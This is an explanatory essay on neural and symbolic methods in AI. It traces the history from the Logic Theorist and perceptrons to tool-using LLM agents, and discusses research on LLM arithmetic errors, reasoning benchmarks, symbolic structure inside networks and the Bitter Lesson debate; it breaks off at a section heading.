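# Neural and symbolic methods in AI, and whether LLM agents should combine them

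## What neural and symbolic methods are, and how the two traditions came apart

Artificial intelligence researchers have used two families of methods since the 1950s. Symbolic methods apply explicit rules to explicit structures such as formulas, programs or plans. Compilers, logic solvers and route planners work this way. Neural methods pass numbers through a network of simple units. Training sets the strengths of the connections between units, called weights, so that the network's outputs fit a large body of examples. Speech recognition and machine translation now rely on neural methods, as do large language models (LLMs), which developers train to predict the next piece of text and then usually train further to follow instructions and reason. Researchers call a system that combines neural and symbolic methods neuro-symbolic, though they disagree about how much symbolic work it must do to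 qualify.

People who build agents now face a practical choice between neural and symbolic methods. An agent is an LLM that runs in a loop where it can call tools, see the results and act again, and many of those tools are symbolic, such as calculators, compilers and proof checkers. For decades, researchers who worked on neural networks and those who worked on symbolic methods belonged to rival camps with their own conferences and journals. The reasons they split still influence the debate over whether to join the methods again. The difference between the methods is easiest to see in a task small enough to follow completely, such as adding two whole numbers.

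### Addition by rule

The long addition taught in schools is a symbolic method. A student writes one number under the other with the units aligned and works from right to left. If the digits in a column are a and b and the incoming carry is c, the student writes the remainder of a + b + c after division by ten, then carries 1 if a + b + c is at least 10 and 0 otherwise. For 478 + 356, the units add up to 14, so the student writes 4 and carries 1. The tens add up to 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, so the student writes 3 and carries 1. The hundreds add up to 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 834.

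The procedure needs no examples, only the table of one-digit sums and the carry rule. It can also be proved correct. After any number of columns, the digits written so far, with the pending carry placed in front, equal the sum of the parts of the two numbers already added. This is trivially true before the first column, and each step keeps it true, so it holds at the end. The proof covers numbers of every length.

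The rule cannot handle input in any other form. A photograph of a shopping bill, or "four hundred and seventy-eight plus a gross", produces nothing useful until a programmer writes more rules for reading it. Somebody also has to know the rule in the first place, which is easy for addition, but nobody has written down a rule that works well for telling a cat from a dog in a photograph.

### Addition by a trained network

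An LLM can easily interpret "a gross". It reads text as tokens, which are short chunks of characters, turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these through many layers. In the transformer, the design used in nearly all LLMs, each layer has an attention step that combines information from different positions in the text and a further step that transforms the result. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. Programmers don't give the network a rule for carrying digits in arithmetic. It also writes its answer from left to right, so unless it works through intermediate steps first, it must produce the hundreds digit before the tens and units digits that determine the carry.

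Researchers who examine the insides of trained models find something like a method for addition. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that for 347 + 231, a model computes 7 + 1, 4 + 3 and 3 + 2 in parallel, in three separate groups of neurons. Altering the activity of the units group changed the units digit of the answer but not the tens or hundreds. Earlier work on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku described a different arrangement, in which one pathway estimates the size of the result while another computes its last digit. Both schemes work for most short sums, but neither is the procedure taught in school.

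In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven configurations of leading models add longer numbers. Most of the models were from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test used 100 random pairs of numbers for every length from 1 to 100 digits. Every model that worked without a code tool fell well below 100% accuracy as the numbers grew, and most already had a noticeable error rate at 20 digits.

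Most of the mistakes were of two kinds. In some, the model had shifted one number sideways relative to the other. In others, it had carried a 1 from a column that summed to 9, or failed to carry from one that summed to 10. Together these accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 also did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Nothing about arithmetic explains this, but it fits the way GPT-5's software splits digits into tokens of three.

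*The Shape of Addition* (2026) traces the carry errors to the geometry of the network's internal states. When a model gets the column sum right but the carry wrong, its internal state tends to lie close to the boundary between two neighbouring digits. A symbolic rule that carries whenever the sum is at least 10 has no such ambiguous region.

Small error rates add up on long inputs. Bie and colleagues found that close-carry errors are roughly independent: if each close column goes wrong with probability p, a sum with n of them comes out right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. About one column in five is close when the digits are random, so a 100-digit sum has around 19 of them, and a hypothetical p of 1% would make about 17% of the answers wrong. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, studied eight repetitive tasks, including list reversal and arithmetic, and found that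 independent errors per output token fit their data badly. They propose instead that slight inaccuracies in the attention steps build up with the length of the input until they cross a threshold and the model produces the wrong token. Accuracy then equals the chance that the sum of q squared standard normal variables stays below q/(rc²), where c is the length of the task, r a noise rate and q roughly the number of plausible wrong tokens. With only r and q adjustable, the formula matched most of the results from some 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, although it failed outright in one case. The two papers count different things, but in both, accuracy is near-perfect on short inputs and declines on longer ones.

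Newer models stay accurate on larger problems. *LLM Mental Math*, an informal multiplication test updated in June 2026, records perfect scores for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 on multiplying two numbers of up to nine digits each. In May 2025 no model had solved the hardest of those problems. But newer models also make unexpected mistakes. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) found that GPT-5.2 misjudged whether the number of 1s in the string 11000 is even. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash counted the items in long lists. Beyond the length at which it became unreliable, 9 of its 56 replies gave the correct count and 49 had the correct last digit. Of the 47 wrong counts, 32 were too low by exactly 100.

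Sato proposes measuring a model's "zero-error horizon", the largest range of problems it solves without a mistake. For the long addition algorithm, this horizon is limited only by the machine's memory. For a trained network, researchers have to find the horizon by testing, and it can be surprisingly small.

None of this means that a network can't hold the rule. Papailiopoulos runs a public contest for the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 test pairs. By his analysis, addition takes three skills: lining up the digits, which attention can do; adding within a column, which the other layers can do; and passing the carry along, which the model can do by writing the answer one digit at a time. The contest began when he set two coding agents the task. One trained a network with 6,080 adjustable numbers, and the other trained one with 1,644.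 The smallest trained entry now has 62, the smallest with weights chosen by hand has 10, and both score 100%.

The distinction between neural and symbolic methods therefore has more to do with how a machine gets its behaviour, and what anyone can then know about that behaviour, than with what networks can represent. Someone who sets ten weights by hand can explain why the network adds. The evidence that the trained network adds is a test on 10,000 of the 10²⁰ possible pairs, which is good evidence but still only a sample.

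### Specifications and checkers

One can use a rule to check an answer as well as to produce it, and much of the present interest in combining the two families comes from checking. Checking requires a specification, a precise statement of what a correct answer must satisfy. For addition, the specification is that the output equals A + B. A checker is a program that accepts or rejects a proposed answer against a specification. For addition, it could subtract B from the proposed sum and accept the answer if the result equals A.

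A checker is sound if it accepts only answers that meet the specification, and complete if it accepts every answer that does. The subtraction check is both. An older method, casting out nines, is complete but not sound, because it accepts every right answer but also some wrong ones. It adds up the digits of the two numbers and of the answer, and compares the remainders after division by nine. Suppose that a model shifts 478 one place to the left and reports 4780 + 356 = 5136. The check accepts this because the digits of 5136 add up to 15, as do those of the correct answer, 834. Shifting a number one place to the left multiplies it by ten, which doesn't change its remainder on division by nine, since ten itself leaves remainder one. Casting out nines always catches a single dropped carry, but it misses a misalignment with no other error, one of the two most common faults reported in *AI-rithmetic*.

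Real checkers often accept wrong answers and reject right ones. The grading program that Bie and colleagues used searches for the digits of the right sum anywhere in the reply. If the sum is 1234, it accepts "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" and rejects "1 234" because of the space. They chose a lenient rule deliberately, and it does little harm when comparing models, but its errors would matter more for an agent that acts on whatever passes. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an intermediate result as accepted once it passes the check, whether or not it is correct.

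"Complete" also describes a search that finds a solution whenever one exists. Trying every possible proof in order of length is complete in this sense, but it is hopeless for most purposes because the number of candidates grows so fast with length.

### From the Logic Theorist to the expert systems

In 1955 and 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 elementary theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. It used heuristics, rules of thumb that steer a search in promising directions, to avoid trying every possibility. The same group then built the General Problem Solver, which compared the current state with the goal and looked for an operation that would reduce the difference. Newell and Simon also watched people solve puzzles and logic problems, and saw that they worked in much the same way, taking a step, considering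 the options and backing up at a dead end.

They drew a general claim from this and published it in 1976 as the physical symbol system hypothesis. A physical symbol system combines symbols into expressions and turns those expressions into new ones. They wrote that such a system has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Sufficiency means that a machine could be intelligent just by manipulating symbols. Necessity is the bolder claim, since it implies that human thought must be symbol manipulation too. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked that claim, arguing that experts mostly act on trained intuition. The roboticist Rodney Brooks later built robots that moved about competently with no symbolic model of their surroundings.

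A lasting difficulty is that the hypothesis is only interesting if a symbol stands for something recognisable, such as a dog or a chess piece. If the bits in a computer's memory count as symbols, then every neural network that runs on a computer is a symbol system and there is nothing left to dispute.

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, from the late 1950s, learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold, otherwise 0. After every wrong answer, a simple procedure adjusts the weights. If some setting of the weights classifies all the training examples correctly, the procedure will eventually find one.

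In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that no such setting exists for many simple functions. The best-known example is exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Each weight must exceed the threshold, because a single 1 must give 1. The threshold cannot be negative, because two zeros must give 0. But two weights that each exceed a non-negative threshold also exceed it when added together, so two ones give 1 when they should give 0. Exclusive or is also the digit written in the first column of a binary sum, so a single perceptron cannot complete even one column of addition, though it can compute the carry.

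An extra layer of units removes the obstacle, and Minsky and Papert knew it. What nobody had was a good way of training the layers in between, and they guessed that the extension would prove sterile. Supporters of neural networks later complained that readers had taken a theorem about one layer for a verdict on the whole approach. How much of the decline that followed was the book's doing is hard to say; symbolic programs were giving the better demonstrations at the time anyway. (GPT-5.2's trouble with the parity of 11000 looks like an echo of this, since exclusive or is parity for two inputs. But a network with many layers can represent parity for five. Training simply did not make it reliable.)

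The symbolic camp soon had problems too. Methods that search through combinations work on toy problems but fail on real ones, where there are too many combinations to search. James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, made this combinatorial explosion his main criticism when he reviewed the field for the British authorities in 1973, and funding shrank in Britain and the United States. The A* search algorithm, from 1968, uses heuristics and is complete, meaning it finds a solution if one exists, but it still takes exponential time in the worst case.

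Edward Feigenbaum at Stanford concluded that general search was too weak and that programs needed knowledge of their subject. He and his colleagues built DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of organic molecules from mass spectrometer readings. MYCIN followed, using about 450 rules to diagnose blood infections. It performed as well as some specialists and considerably better than junior doctors. Both were expert systems, which combined if-then rules taken from human specialists with a general program that chained the rules together. Expert systems were also the first symbolic AI to make money. At the computer maker DEC, the XCON system cut the time needed to configure an order from as much as 90 days to about 90 minutes.

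Expert systems depended on knowledge that was expensive to collect and maintain. Somebody had to interview specialists and turn their answers into rules, but specialists often can't explain how they reach a judgement. Each new rule could interact with the old ones, and the rules needed revision whenever the products or the medicine changed. The systems also failed abruptly on problems outside their domain. For example, a program with rules only for identifying blood infections couldn't recognize that a patient had a different kind of problem. Doug Lenat's Cyc project tried to fix this by writing down common sense one fact at a time. The commercial boom in expert systems was over by the late 1980s.

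In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) attribute the failure of the logic-only programme to three causes: almost no real application comes with complete knowledge, few statements about the world are categorically true, and logic handles raw sensory data badly. Even a 16-by-16-pixel black-and-white image, they point out, has 2²⁵⁶ possible states. Both advocate combining neural and symbolic methods, and Gary Marcus is one of the best-known critics of purely neural AI, which makes their concession about logic somewhat more credible.

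### The networks come back

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a usable form of the missing training method, backpropagation. They replaced the perceptron's hard threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight produces a small change in the output. This makes it possible to use calculus to train every layer. The procedure runs the network forward, measures the error, works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Networks trained this way could learn exclusive or. By 1989 Yann LeCun's group had trained networks to read handwritten digits, which no one had done well with rules.

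The revival brought back the old dispute. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that networks could not account for the systematic structure of thought, and Marcus pressed a related objection from the late 1990s on. A few researchers tried to combine the two approaches. The KBANN system of 1994, for instance, put logical rules into a network and extracted rules from it after training. For most practical purposes, though, networks remained one technique among many, limited by a shortage of data and computing power.

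Both shortages eased around 2012. Large collections of labelled images had become available, and graphics processors, which were made for video games, suited the arithmetic of neural networks. In 2012 a network called AlexNet beat every other entry in the ImageNet image-classification contest by a wide margin. Neural networks had similar success in speech recognition and translation within a few years. Symbolic methods remained in use in computer algebra, proof assistants and compilers, where people need the answer to be exactly right, but many researchers stopped thinking of that work as AI.

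Neither neural nor symbolic methods alone had been enough for Go. The rules fit on a page, but a typical position allows about two hundred legal moves, so exhaustive search is infeasible, and nobody could write down what makes a position good. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined neural networks with a tree search. One network estimates how likely a strong player would be to choose each legal move. Another estimates who will win from a given position. The search program keeps an explicit tree of positions and explores it many thousands of times. Each time, it follows moves that have done well so far, or that the first network rates highly and the search has seldom tried. At the edge of the tree, it adds a new position, estimates who will win from there, and passes that estimate back up the branch. After the search, it plays the move it explored most.

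The program guarantees that every move is legal, and the networks make the search feasible, but neither guarantees that the chosen move is the best one. Training also took a very large number of games. Forbus, writing for the OECD, estimates that a person would have to live about 6,800 years to see as many games as AlphaGo did.

### Kautz's classes

By this time, so many designs combined neural and symbolic methods that they needed a classification. The computer scientist Henry Kautz proposed one in a 2020 lecture to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, using a notation in which word order and brackets show which part contains the other or feeds into it.

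| Kautz's notation | How the parts fit together | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic Neuro symbolic | Words or other symbols go in and come out, with only a network in between | GPT-3 |
| Symbolic[Neuro] | A symbolic program calls a network as a subroutine | AlphaGo |
| Neuro \| Symbolic | A network turns raw data into symbols, and a symbolic program reasons about them | The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, which answers questions about pictures |
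| Neuro: Symbolic → Neuro | A symbolic program produces or labels the examples from which a network learns | A network that learns calculus from the output of a computer algebra system |
| Neuro_Symbolic | Rules determine the structure of the network | Logic Tensor Networks, which turn logical formulas into a form that training can optimise |
| Neuro[Symbolic] | Symbolic reasoning takes place inside the network | The networks for modal and temporal logic by Artur d'Avila Garcez, Luís Lamb and Dov Gabbay |

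The class at the top of the table includes every LLM, because words are symbols, so it counts even the most purely neural systems as neuro-symbolic. The other classes have little in common except that they involve both neural and symbolic methods. AlphaGo runs its symbolic part on every move, whereas a network that learned calculus from a computer algebra system runs no symbolic part after training and has none of that system's guarantees.

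Later definitions are hardly tighter. In *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) allow the symbolic component to be any computer program. They count physics-based machine learning as largely neuro-symbolic, and likewise ordinary industrial products in which hand-written code surrounds a trained model. Belle and Marcus speak of a "broad church". In a footnote, they leave open whether attaching a Python interpreter to an LLM counts in the same way as attaching a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be made true. The same uncertainty underlies the argument over whether Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code is neuro-symbolic.

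The term "neuro-symbolic" is so broad that a claim such as "neuro-symbolic systems are more reliable" cannot really be tested. One has to ask what the symbolic part of each system does, when it runs, and whether it produces the answer, checks it, or only helped with training.

### Language models that call tools

AlphaGo's designers decided in advance when the network would run and what the search would do with its output. With LLMs, the network began to call other programs instead. An early public example was the Wolfram Alpha extension that ChatGPT gained in 2023, which connected it to a symbolic question-answering service. Asked for the distance from Chicago to Tokyo, ChatGPT alone might produce a plausible but wrong figure. With the extension, as Belle and Marcus describe it, the system translated the question into a lookup. Much later work followed the pattern of two research systems,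 ReAct (2022) and Toolformer (2023). ReAct had a model alternate between writing out its reasoning and using an outside tool, so that each result could inform the next step. Toolformer trained a model to decide when to call a tool and what input to send.

An LLM can only write text, so an ordinary program around it, called the harness, carries out its tool calls. The harness also runs the loop, gives the model its tools and enforces the rules. When the model writes a request in an agreed format, the harness detects it, runs the calculator or compiler, and adds the output to the text from which the model continues. The harness consists entirely of explicit rules, which is another reason it is hard to say what counts as "neuro-symbolic".

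The gain is large for addition. Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution. It usually wrote a short Python script to compute the sum, and it was the only configuration whose accuracy did not fall substantially as the numbers grew. Its remaining mistakes came from answering without the tool or copying the script's result incorrectly. Chiatti and colleagues describe the same weakness in general terms: even when a tool is correct, the outcome depends on which tool the model selects and how it uses the result, and an early mistake in a long task can affect every later step.

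## The argument that each method supplies what the other lacks

When an LLM uses Python to add long numbers, the neural network interprets the request and Python does the arithmetic. Advocates of neuro-symbolic AI generalise from cases like this. They argue that neural networks learn from raw data but can't guarantee their results, while symbolic methods guarantee their results but need hand-made rules and exact input. Since a single system can have both strengths, they conclude that reliable AI needs both methods. The survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compares neural and symbolic methods to the two systems that some psychologists distinguish in human thought, one fast and intuitive, the other slow and deliberate.

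The premises imply that a combination would outperform existing neural networks and rule systems. The conclusion that a combination is *needed* also requires that neither method can acquire the other's strength by itself. The oldest part of the debate is about whether a neural network can acquire the strength of symbolic methods.

### Systematicity and variables

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn observed that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this systematicity and explained it by supposing that thoughts are built from reusable parts that keep their meaning in any position. A neural network need not have such parts, since an engineer could build one with a unit for "John loves Mary" and no way to represent the reverse. They argued that if a network lacks structured parts, its designers cannot explain why thought is systematic,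 and if it has them, it is a symbol system whose units and connections are only its implementation, like the transistors in a computer.

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, replied that networks approximate symbol systems without exactly implementing them. He also worked out how a vector, or list of numbers, could represent structure. If a network only added up one vector per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have identical representations. Smolensky gave each position, or role, its own vector. His method puts a word, or filler, into a role by multiplying every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector, an operation called the tensor product. The sum of these products for all the filler-role pairs represents the whole sentence.

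Multiplying each filler by its role's vector and adding the results keeps track of order. For example, let the letter A be 1 and C be 3, and let the roles be first = (1, 0) and second = (0, 1). Then CA becomes 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), while AC becomes (1, 3). As long as no role's vector is a weighted sum of the others, a simple linear calculation recovers which filler occupies which role.

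Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that only the sum is physically present in such a network, so the parts cannot cause anything. They added that showing how a network *could* be systematic does not explain why minds always are.

Gary Marcus gave the dispute a more testable form in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* and restated it in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020). A rule such as y = x + 2 applies to every number, including numbers nobody has tried, because x is a variable that can take any value. Marcus trained a multilayer perceptron, a network with a layer of units between input and output, to copy binary numbers, using only even ones. People who see 0010 copied as 0010 and 1000 copied as 1000 expect 1111 to be copied as 1111. The network typically gave 1110, because its last output had always been 0 in training and what it had learned about the other digits didn't carry over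 to that one. Adding layers didn't help. Seven-month-old infants, by contrast, picked up the pattern in "la ta ta" and recognised it in syllables they had not heard before.

The example depends heavily on how the network is wired, as Marcus concedes. A network that applied the same weights to every digit would pass, because what it learned from one digit would apply to all the others. Transformers do reuse their weights across positions, so the failure of a 1990s perceptron is poor evidence about them. But a transformer can also score perfectly on examples like its training data and still have learned a different rule from the one its users have in mind.

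### Apple's tests of reasoning models

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple looked for this kind of failure in LLMs. They started from GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems that developers may have accidentally included in training data. They turned 100 of the problems into templates, with variables in place of the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. They then made some problems longer, and in another version they inserted a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones.

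The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of six of the 25 models.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
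| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally. The weakest evidence for this comes from changing the names and numbers. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts, 2025) objects that several of the reported effects are not statistically significant. The spread between the 50 versions is also about what chance would produce. If a model has a 79% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores on sets of 100 questions will have a standard deviation of about 4 points, and Gemma's was 3.

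Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops they report are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They reply that someone who understands a problem solves every version of it, not 79% of them, and that someone who doesn't understand it solves none. This is a fair description of an addition program, but it may be too strict a standard for a schoolchild.

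The extra clauses and irrelevant remarks lowered accuracy by more than chance would explain. Arithmetic errors account for only part of the drop. In the longest problems, 97.1% of Gemma's equations were correct, so a five-equation solution would contain no arithmetic errors about 86% of the time, but Gemma scored only 42%. Putting eight solved versions of the same problem into the prompt did not restore most models' accuracy on problems with irrelevant remarks, although a few weaker models improved a lot. Some of the remarks might also mislead a person. One problem asks how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a reader could reasonably think the donations matter.

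The table also shows that the problem was shrinking quickly. Two extra clauses lowered Gemma's score by 45 points, GPT-4o's by 7 and o1-preview's by only 2. OpenAI had trained o1-preview to reason at length before answering. The irrelevant remarks lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 41 points and o1-preview's by 19. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested such reasoning models on puzzles that could be made gradually harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The other puzzles involved swapping checkers, ferrying people across a river and rearranging blocks. The researchers ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without extended reasoning, 25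 times for each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move.

On easy puzzles the reasoning models did no better than the ordinary ones, and sometimes worse. They did better on harder puzzles, but beyond a certain size both kinds scored close to zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed once there were eight disks, which take 255. Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models also wrote less reasoning, though they had plenty of tokens left. Most important here, accuracy collapsed at about the same size even when the prompt contained the complete algorithm and the model only had to carry it out.

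In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) found a clear mistake in the work of Shojaee and colleagues. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing of this comment. The river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, but Shojaee and colleagues counted every attempt at these versions as a failure. The mistake does not affect the smaller cases. Claude failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, and usually went wrong after about four moves.

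Lawsen also objects that the Tower of Hanoi tests whether a model will write out a long answer. Some models wrote that they would stop to keep the answer short. But at about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, and Lawsen admits that most models failed well before that. A small error rate per token would explain more of the collapse. Eight disks need about 2,550 tokens. If each token has a 99.99% chance of being right, the whole list is right 77% of the time; at 99.9%, it is right 8% of the time. But a constant error rate doesn't explain all the results, because Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks and after move 100 with ten.

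Lawsen then asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks. In a small number of trials, they nearly always succeeded. The function is a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have remembered it. The Lua interpreter then works through the 32,767 moves. Lawsen offers this result as a defence of the models' reasoning, and it may be one, but it also supports giving them an interpreter.

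Neither Apple paper describes a current model. The newer arithmetic tests suggest that failures now generally occur on larger problems but are still hard to predict.

### Symbols inside the network

Accuracy tests can't distinguish a network that lacks symbolic structure from one that has it but uses it imperfectly. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), including Smolensky, looked inside ordinary networks to test whether they learn his tensor products without being designed to use them.

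They first choose the fillers and roles by hand. In a piece of code, for example, a role might be "second letter in the list that is the value of x". They then fit an equation, W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b, to the vectors that the network produces. fᵢ and rᵢ are the vectors for the fillers and roles, ⊗ is the tensor product, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result. Training adjusts the filler and role vectors, W and b until the equation's output is as close as possible to the network's own vectors. Finally, they replace the network's vectors with the equation's output and let the rest of the network run. If it still gives the right answer, the equation has captured what the network was using.

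The method can fail, which makes its successes informative. For small networks that reverse a list of letters, an equation whose roles were positions counted from the left worked badly, while one with positions counted from the right worked almost perfectly. With positions counted from both ends, the equation worked in at least 97% of cases on average for each of the 12 combinations of task and network design.

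The main test used GPT-OSS-20b, an LLM whose weights OpenAI has published, on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of code, and three ways of rewriting a sentence. McCoy and colleagues replaced the vectors for the entire variable input in every layer. Accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's on every task.

They also edited single parts. For −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the vector for "3 in this position" and added the one for "8 in this position", and the model answered −34 instead of −14. Moving "polite" from the object of a sentence to its subject also worked. Across 31 types of edit, the success rate averaged 90.3%. These results bear on Fodor and McLaughlin's complaint that parts of a sum cannot cause anything, because replacing one part with another changes the answer just as swapping the words would.

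Fodor and Pylyshyn might see this as the second horn of their dilemma, in which the networks that work turn out to be symbol systems. McCoy and colleagues think the fit is too loose for that, and one of their results supports them. They trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from the vector that GPT-OSS produces for the full stop at the end. The network got 71% of complex sentences exactly right from GPT-OSS's own vectors and 96% from the equation's versions, which it had never seen in training. The most likely explanation is that GPT-OSS has the symbolic structure plus some noise, which the equation removes.

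The experiments give much less evidence about reasoning than about representation. The equation replaces the model's encoding of the question, but the network still computes the answer in a way nobody has described. The researchers also wrote the program that assigns the roles, for short inputs built from templates, so they haven't shown that the same structure exists for ordinary text. Structured vectors also do not ensure structured behaviour. Earlier networks trained on sentences in which "hedgehog" was only ever the subject often made errors when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may build orderly representations only for the combinations it was trained on.

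Even so, if the finding holds up, a network can have working symbols without a separate symbolic part. The fact that a task needs symbols then doesn't show that the system needs a symbolic module. The network still lacks the guarantee that a rule will work every time. An edit that works nine times in ten is strong evidence of structure, but that success rate would be too low for a carry rule in arithmetic.

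### What a symbolic guarantee covers

Ordinary software provides the best support for the claim that symbolic methods guarantee their results. Marcus gives the example of a processor's bit-shift instruction, which works on values it has never processed because engineers defined it for every bit rather than training it on examples. He contrasts this with a network that learned to add up a row of ones, but could add only six and failed from seven onwards.

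The guarantee has conditions, however. Marcus sets aside bugs and errors in the programmer's logic, but users of real software have to deal with them. A valid inference from a false rule can lead to a false conclusion, as the builders of expert systems knew. A complete search is also no help if it takes too long, which is the first limit of symbolic AI that Yang and colleagues list.

Machines can now produce rules themselves, so the other half of the claim, that people must write them, is out of date. Microsoft Excel's Flash Fill infers a small program from a few examples the user types. Chiatti and colleagues describe AnyBURL, which learns explicit rules from a database of facts, such as patterns that link drugs, genes and symptoms. LLMs now write programs on request. Learned rules are as exact as handwritten ones, though not necessarily as correct.

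Whether a combined system keeps the strengths of both methods depends on where they are connected. The best case is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for mathematics, in which a neural network suggests steps and the proof assistant Lean checks them. A bad suggestion wastes time but cannot make Lean accept a false theorem. This guarantee holds because the problem is already in formal language when Lean receives it.

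When the network also has to translate the question into formal terms, the solver's guarantee covers only the steps after the translation. If the network formalises 90% of questions correctly and the solver never errs, about 10% of the answers will be valid derivations from the wrong premises, which may be harder to spot than ordinary mistakes. It is therefore wrong to describe this arrangement as "no loss", although the solver still helps because its accuracy does not fall as derivations get longer.

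Other losses are less obvious. Some designers turn a logical rule into a penalty that the network learns to avoid, which makes violations rarer but still possible. Chiatti and colleagues point out that AlphaProof cannot explain why it proposes a particular lemma, so an explicit proof does not make the search for it explainable. A strict symbolic format may also remove useful noise. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the noise in a network's symbols helps it handle language that doesn't divide neatly into symbols.

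### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument against building human knowledge into AI is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Marcus quotes its central claim, that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Sutton describes a cycle that he sees in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build what they know about a subject into their programs, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off. Meanwhile computation gets cheaper, and eventually a simpler method that can use more of it outperforms theirs.

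"The Bitter Lesson" names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation, although people often cite the essay as a case for neural networks against symbolic AI. The machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 won by searching enormous numbers of positions, which is a thoroughly symbolic method. Sutton opposes hand-written content, such as the rules of MYCIN or the facts in Cyc. His objection does not apply to a compiler or a logic solver, which contains no advice about medicine or chess. A loop in which a model proposes answers and a program checks them can use more computation by running longer, so his lesson counts in its favour, provided that the checker does not itself depend on a large amount of hand-written knowledge.

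Marcus replied that Sutton's examples come from closed domains such as games, whereas common sense is open-ended. He showed that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, gave "at my mom's house" as the location of clothes left at the dry cleaner's and counted seventeen frogs on a log instead of seven. He predicted that systems without detailed internal models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2". Larger language models trained in much the same way now answer such questions easily, which weakens his reply. The prediction could still be right, because these larger systems may have developed internal models of the world, as the findings about symbols in networks would suggest. If so, they developed them through learning, as Sutton would expect.

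The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in his 2019 reply, "A Better Lesson", that successful systems still relied on human ingenuity, but in a different place. Image-recognition networks reuse the same weights across the whole picture because a person realised that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears. Go is another example. DeepMind trained a Go program "without human knowledge", meaning without records of human games, but its engineers still built in the rules and the tree search. Marcus notes that the network plays worse without the search.

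### Necessary, useful now, or useful later

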